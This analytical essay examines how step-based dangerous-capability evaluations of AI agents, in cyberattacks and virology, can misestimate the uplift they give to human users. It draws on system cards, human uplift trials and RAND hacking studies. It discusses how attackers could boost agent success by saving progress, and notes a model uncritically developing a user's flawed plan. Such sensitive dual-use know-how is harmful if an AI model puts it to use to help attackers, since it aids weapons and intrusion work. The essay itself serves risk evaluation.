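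A person who saves the agent's progress therefore moves the case towards the weaker guarantee. This is an inference from the model of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, not a result they report. Under their formulas, if the agent can save its progress after the second of four steps, it needs two runs of two successes instead of one run of four, and its chance of finishing is about (B × p²)² ÷ 2.

The table applies this to the earlier example (a success rate of 0.001 and 100 attempts) and to the published record. The last column uses the simple calculation throughout, so it shows 169 and 9 rather than the 185 and 10 from the more exact methods.

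| Where the person saves progress | Chance of finishing in the example | Attempts covered by the published record |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 in 10 billion | 169 |
| After the second step | About 5 in a billion | 20 |
| After every step | About 4 in a million | 9 |

In the example, one save point in the middle makes the agent about 50 times more likely to finish, so most of what the published record guaranteed no longer holds. The person doesn't need to know how to do any of the steps, but does need to recognise when the agent has completed one.

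Saving progress may also undermine the transport assumption. Someone choosing which states to save will probably save the promising ones, so the agent's later attempts won't start from typical states.

An attacker can't save every kind of progress. For example, restoring their own computer doesn't restore access to a network whose owners have changed the passwords. A full-reset guarantee could therefore be reasonable if the target forces the agent to start again and the attacker can't prevent it. A developer would need to show this for the particular harm, since a proxy task without active defenders provides no evidence of it.

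Without such evidence, the safer guarantee is the one for an agent that keeps its progress. It holds under either rule because, in this model, keeping progress never makes the agent less likely to finish. But with the published record, it covers only 10 attempts, which almost any attacker could exceed. To extend it to 185 attempts, evaluators would need just over 200 failures at each of the four milestones instead of 10.

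## What can these results show about help to a human user?

A person needs little skill at a task to save an agent's progress, but many users can do more, such as completing a step the agent keeps failing or noticing that its work is wrong. Tests of the agent alone don't measure these contributions, so evaluators can only infer uplift from the agent's results, and they may overestimate or underestimate it.

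### One agent, two users

An agent started from prepared states might pass the steps of the four-step task (survey a network, recognise a flaw, gain access, retrieve a file) 90%, 1%, 95% and 95% of the time. If those rates hold in real runs, it will finish about 0.8% of them. An evaluator who does 30 end-to-end runs would then have a more than 75% chance of seeing no successes.

The agent does three of the four steps very well, so a developer would be wrong to conclude from those failures that it has no useful competence. How much this competence helps depends on the user. Suppose a novice working alone would pass the steps 20%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the time, and a security specialist 60%, 90%, 30% and 50%. Suppose also that whichever of the user and the agent is better at a step does it, and that each can continue from the other's work without loss.

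| User | Finishes alone | Finishes with the agent | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.002% | 0.8% | 0.8 | about 400 |
| Specialist | 8.1% | 73% | 65 | 9 |

The agent gives the novice a far larger relative gain, but the specialist gains far more percentage points, so an evaluator who worries only about novices would miss most of the added risk.

The same example shows how restarts can overstate uplift. The agent's two 95% success rates come from states in which an expert has already found the flaw, and the novice would almost never reach that point, even with the agent. A high success rate from a prepared state matters to a user only in proportion to their chance of reaching a comparable state.

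With the agent's help, the novice reaches the third step 0.9% of the time. Even if the agent never failed after that, the novice would finish less than 1% of the time.

A novice who does reach the step may arrive with worse work than the expert's and not know it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), a report published with the model, describes a test in which specialists and non-specialists used the model to plan biological and chemical attacks. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while the others carried forward the errors that a restart from a correct state removes.

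### When one weak step is enough

Low step success can support an inability argument with little testing. If a step is necessary, nobody can finish the task more often than they pass that step. An agent that passes a necessary step at most 1% of the time therefore has at most a 1% chance of finishing the whole task in a single attempt, however good it is at everything else. This makes a bottleneck assessment attractive, since it tests the model on the steps that evaluators expect to stop most attackers.

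The limit requires no assumption about how the other steps are related, unlike an estimate made by multiplying all the step rates. It still depends on the transport assumption, and it applies to a person using the agent only under three further conditions.

First, the evaluators must have tested a step that actually holds attackers back. In biology, the hardest step may be physical work that a language model can describe but not perform. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Anthropic wrote that surveyed experts generally thought hands-on know-how was important, though some suspected others of overstating it as a barrier. If hands-on work is the main barrier, a test of written protocols reveals little about whether a model can help people past it. The test is a better guide to the risk if the doubters are right, because written protocols then matter more.

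Second, the evaluators must have brought out the model's full ability. For this reason, Anthropic usually tests a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. But on one of the 2025 virology tasks, the final versions of the models scored higher than the helpful-only versions, so testing only the helpful-only versions would have understated what users could get from the product.

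Third, the user must have no other way past the step. The specialist in the example passes the agent's worst step 90% of the time, so the agent's 1% pass rate there is almost no guide to what the two can do together. Who could make up for a failure depends on its cause. In 2025, Anthropic examined whether its agents failed biology tasks because of poor long-term reasoning, gaps in knowledge or trouble operating their environment. A patient organiser might make up for the first, a biologist for the second and a programmer for the third.

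### Anthropic's long-form virology tasks

Anthropic uses step scores in two virology tasks, which it built with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science to test whether an agent could plan the acquisition of a pathogen. The main components of each task are workflow design, which concerns the overall process, and laboratory protocols, the instructions for carrying it out.

Success requires the agent to complete every subtask accurately. But the published scores are fractions, and Anthropic grades its end-to-end biology tasks by how close the output comes to a working solution. A score of 0.83 therefore probably means that an attempt was mostly right, not that the model succeeded 83% of the time.

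In May 2025, Anthropic treated a score below 0.50 as evidence that a model lacked the capability that would require stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, and a score above 0.80 as evidence that it had that capability. Scores in between called for more testing. By April 2026, the cards listed only the 0.80 threshold, as a benchmark of "notable capability".

| Model | System card | Task 1 | Task 2 |
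|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.55 | 0.635 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.802 | 0.872 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The 2025 scores are higher than a user should expect from a single attempt. For the first task, Anthropic reported the best of five attempts. For the second, it reported a "pass@5" score, which normally counts a success if any of five attempts works. If all the subtasks were equally hard, a pass@5 of 0.72 would mean that the model passed each one only about 22% of the time in a single attempt (1 − 0.28^(1/5)). The single-attempt rate would be higher if some subtasks were much easier than others, but it could still be well below 72%.

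Scores on the first task have barely moved since Opus 4, even though the models have improved enormously at other things. The tasks can no longer separate one new model from another, and small differences around the 0.80 line mean little. Mythos 5 fell just below it, with 0.77. In that model's card, Anthropic explains that its answers were shorter and often skipped small sub-steps that the rubric credits, and does not treat the drop as evidence of a real decline. Anthropic was right to do this, because a developer who wanted to argue that its model lacked the ability could have cited the same 0.77 as a score below the line.

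A combined score also does not show which component improved. Anthropic attributes the gains from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mainly to the design portion of the tasks, so the total rose without comparable progress on laboratory protocols. The 2025 description does not specify whether an agent that makes a mistake in one subtask continues from its own flawed work or from a corrected version. If it continues from a corrected version, a high score would be closer to an average of success rates on separate steps, each started from a prepared state, than to a result for the whole task.

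### How a trial with people changed the picture in 2025

Sonnet 4's scores of 0.55 and 0.635 were both too high to rule out the dangerous capability, and Anthropic relied on other evidence to conclude that the model fell short of it. That evidence included a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards.

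The first group's plans averaged 25% on Deloitte's rubric, compared with 42% for people using Sonnet 4 and 63% for people using Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. All the participants made critical mistakes.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of at most 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic released the model with the stricter safeguards because it considered the result too close to that limit.

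The upper threshold had a flaw that supports this caution. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone using the model would have been an uplift of only 4 times, and no model could have reached 5. If raw uplift means the difference between the two averages, it could not have exceeded 0.75 either. A higher control average lowers the largest ratio a model can reach, which makes it harder to show with a ratio that the model is dangerous.

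### Mythos Preview and the higher weapons threshold

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview confirms the scores of 0.81 and 0.94, both above the benchmark. It also concludes that the model did not cross the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The scores are compatible with that conclusion because Anthropic uses the virology tasks as evidence about a lower threshold.

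A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether its model had crossed this threshold and applied strong safeguards regardless. A score on a known procedure could not determine whether a model crosses the higher threshold, which concerns significant help to more capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, in creating new weapons with effects far beyond those of COVID-19.

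Anthropic based the decision mainly on expert judgment and trials with people. More than a dozen experts tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help, then rated its contribution from 0 to 4. A 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant that it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. If at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a meaningful sign that the model might have the higher capability.

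In a second test, ten biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience each had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model. Graders judged that no plan both drew heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. The model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The experts, by contrast, consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. In these tests, then, the model was better at speeding up people who already knew the field than at replacing them.

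However, Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter of human scores on one automated test, a biological design problem that leading specialists had also attempted. Anthropic called this result an early indicator, necessary for the higher capability but not enough to establish it.

### Most of the steps right, and no working protocol

A third trial in the same card shows that a high step score can be far from useful help. Biologists with PhDs tried to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult published procedure. The grading rubric included 18 critical points, and a mistake at any one would make the procedure fail.

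The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. They did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical mistakes. In five runs without a human partner, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical mistakes.

At 4.0 mistakes, the agent passed about 78% of the 18 critical points, which seems close to the 0.81 it scored on the first virology task. If it passed each point independently at that rate, only about 1% of its protocols would have no critical mistakes (0.78^18). Anthropic's threshold for concern was an average below 1.8 mistakes in the assisted group. By the same calculation, about 15% of protocols would have no critical mistakes at an average of 1.8, so the threshold wasn't unreasonably low. Real mistakes probably cluster, which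 would make flawless protocols more common than these figures suggest.

The people and the unaided agent did about equally well, though five runs are too few for a close comparison. The agent's own result was a fair guide to what these users could achieve with it, but a specialist who could find and repair the four mistakes could do much better.

Tests made up of separate questions make a model look even more capable. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on laboratory troubleshooting questions within their own specialities. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the test but still could not write a single protocol without a fatal mistake.

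### A threshold that changed, and stronger signs of help

The judgment on Mythos Preview also depended on how Anthropic interpreted its threshold. The company conceded that, on a very literal interpretation, this model and many others already gave "significant help" to dangerous groups by making them more productive. It chose a stricter interpretation, under which a model must provide something like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording to match.

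Anthropic had done so by July, when it published the card for Claude Opus 5. A model now crosses the higher threshold if a well-resourced team can use it in place of a scarce specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. This question is clearer, and trials can address it by comparing teams with and without specialists. But the new threshold gives little weight to help for people who already have the expertise. The specialist in the four-step example goes from 8% to 73%, and a test of whether the agent can replace a specialist would not measure that gain.

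Anthropic ran no trials with people for Opus 5. It had only automated results, including scores of 0.802 and 0.872 on the virology tasks, which were about as good as those of Mythos 5. It concluded that Opus 5 was below the higher threshold partly because other evidence suggested that Mythos 5 was the stronger model. This kind of argument depends on the quality of the trials on the older model and of the comparison between the two models.

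Those trials had produced stronger signs of help than the ones on Mythos Preview. Six teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. Two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams. If the model had made the two kinds of team equally good, general teams would take the top two places one time in five, so the result is consistent with the model having done this but doesn't establish it. Because all six teams had the model, the exercise also doesn't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

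When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. Anthropic thinks that the model largely closed the gap but that specialists still noticed technical problems others missed. The company again judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, citing weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch.

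### Outside criticism

The most detailed outside criticism is of the decision on Mythos 5.1, which relied on the same kinds of evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold. But it argues that the conclusion depends too heavily on subjective ratings from a panel that may have had fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated help with chemical weapons.

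The number of experts limits what a result with no top ratings can show. If none of three experts gives the top rating, the formula for a record with no successes gives a 97.5% upper limit of 71% on the share of such experts who would give it. The limit falls to 34% with nine experts, just over the one-third that Anthropic had treated as a warning sign in April, and to 25% with 13. The chemistry experts also disagreed widely. Two thought Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

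According to the review, the automated biological design test may also have understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours, while the model had one million tokens and two hours of tool use. The review estimates that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and it recommends that Anthropic raise the model's budget or show how the score changes with the budget. Its most serious criticism is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the biological and chemical evidence, although the company had shared a similar version of the model with outsiders for other risks.

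Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about the November card for the next model. He agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold, but he wants to know what result would have crossed it and doubts that the present method would give advance warning of a model that did. He quotes results from two planning exercises in which 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' opinions can't replace a comparison with a group working without the model, and a report can score low on feasibility even if the model helped a great deal.

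### RAND's hacking challenges

A reassuring result from a cybersecurity trial with human users soon went out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the research organisation RAND gave people capture-the-flag challenges to see whether AI improved their results. The participants included novices and fairly technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours, and those given AI used leading models from August 2025 as chatbots. The trial found no statistically significant improvement from AI, and even people with AI almost never solved the harder challenges.

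In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a scaffold that lets a model run commands. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the human operator did little except deal with programs that had stopped responding.

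No novices took part in the second study. Sperisen and colleagues showed that the agents needed almost no expertise from their operator, and inferred that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same. The inference is reasonable for these challenges, because the agents left so little for a person to do. It is less well supported for a real attack, in which someone has to choose a target and respond to defenders. They conclude that future tests need active defenders.

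The two studies used different models in different ways, so we can't tell how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting them act. Either way, the first result was a poor basis for an inability argument meant to hold for later models. The participants had to carry out the chatbot's advice themselves, while an attacker with an agent can leave that work to the agent.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had made, which saved time and money. This leftover work was something like a prepared state, although no evaluator had built it. A run on a machine that another agent has already entered is therefore no longer unaided, and its measured time and cost will be too low.

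Novices may not have to produce the states from which evaluators restart an agent, which weakens the objection that they never could. Sperisen and colleagues point out that agents could exploit real systems more quickly where the owners had only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in. A novice could also begin with a stronger model and continue with a cheaper one. The objection is much stronger in biology, where an intermediate state may be a physical sample, which a model cannot leave on a disk.

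Anthropic deliberately tested something similar in its biological design test, where it gave models eight reports from Mythos Preview's earlier attempts, with their scores, and asked them to do better. Opus 5 was slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall without the reports, but slightly behind on every measure but one with them. A developer who tested only fresh attempts would have picked the wrong model for a user with earlier work to build on. Most results improved with the reports, but Anthropic also raised the time limit from 2 hours to 24 and the token limit from one million to two million, so the higher limits may explain some of the improvement.

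### What evaluators should report

Readers can judge a claim about uplift only if they know how the evaluators produced each step result. At a minimum, a report should give the source of every starting state, what information it gave the agent, how the same agent did in unaided runs, and which necessary steps nobody tested. It should also show how the intended users do from the same states without the model, because a high success rate may reflect a step that anyone could do.

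An invented report on the four-step task might look like this:

| Step | Source of the state | What it revealed | Agent from that state | Agent in 30 unaided runs | Novices from that state, without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Survey the network | Ordinary start | Nothing extra | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 4 of 20 |
| 2. Recognise the flaw | Expert's survey | Which machines matter | 6 of 30 | 5 of the 27 that got there | 1 of 20 |
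| 3. Gain access | Expert's notes | The flaw and its location | 24 of 30 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 20 |
| 4. Retrieve the file | Stronger model's run | A saved password | 28 of 30 | 1 of 2 | 5 of 20 |
| Avoid active defenders | Not tested | | | | |

The agent finished one in 30 unaided runs, and the second step looks like its main obstacle. Novices do as badly at the third step as at the second. At the third step, the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it starts from the expert's notes, compared with 5% for novices. This is strong evidence that the agent can help anyone who already knows the flaw. The unaided success rate of 2 in 5 can't confirm or contradict the 80% figure, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 85%.

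The fourth result is harder to use because the stronger model left a password behind. The evaluators should repeat the test without the password before counting the result as evidence of help. Given the last row, success on the four steps doesn't show that a novice could attack a defended network, and a developer would need to test the agent against defenders before arguing that they would stop it.

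An attacker who exploits a published flaw starts with much the same information as the expert's notes contain, so the notes don't make the third result unrealistic for that attacker. If the last two rates hold for that attacker, the agent would get from the flaw to the file about 75% of the time (0.80 × 0.93).
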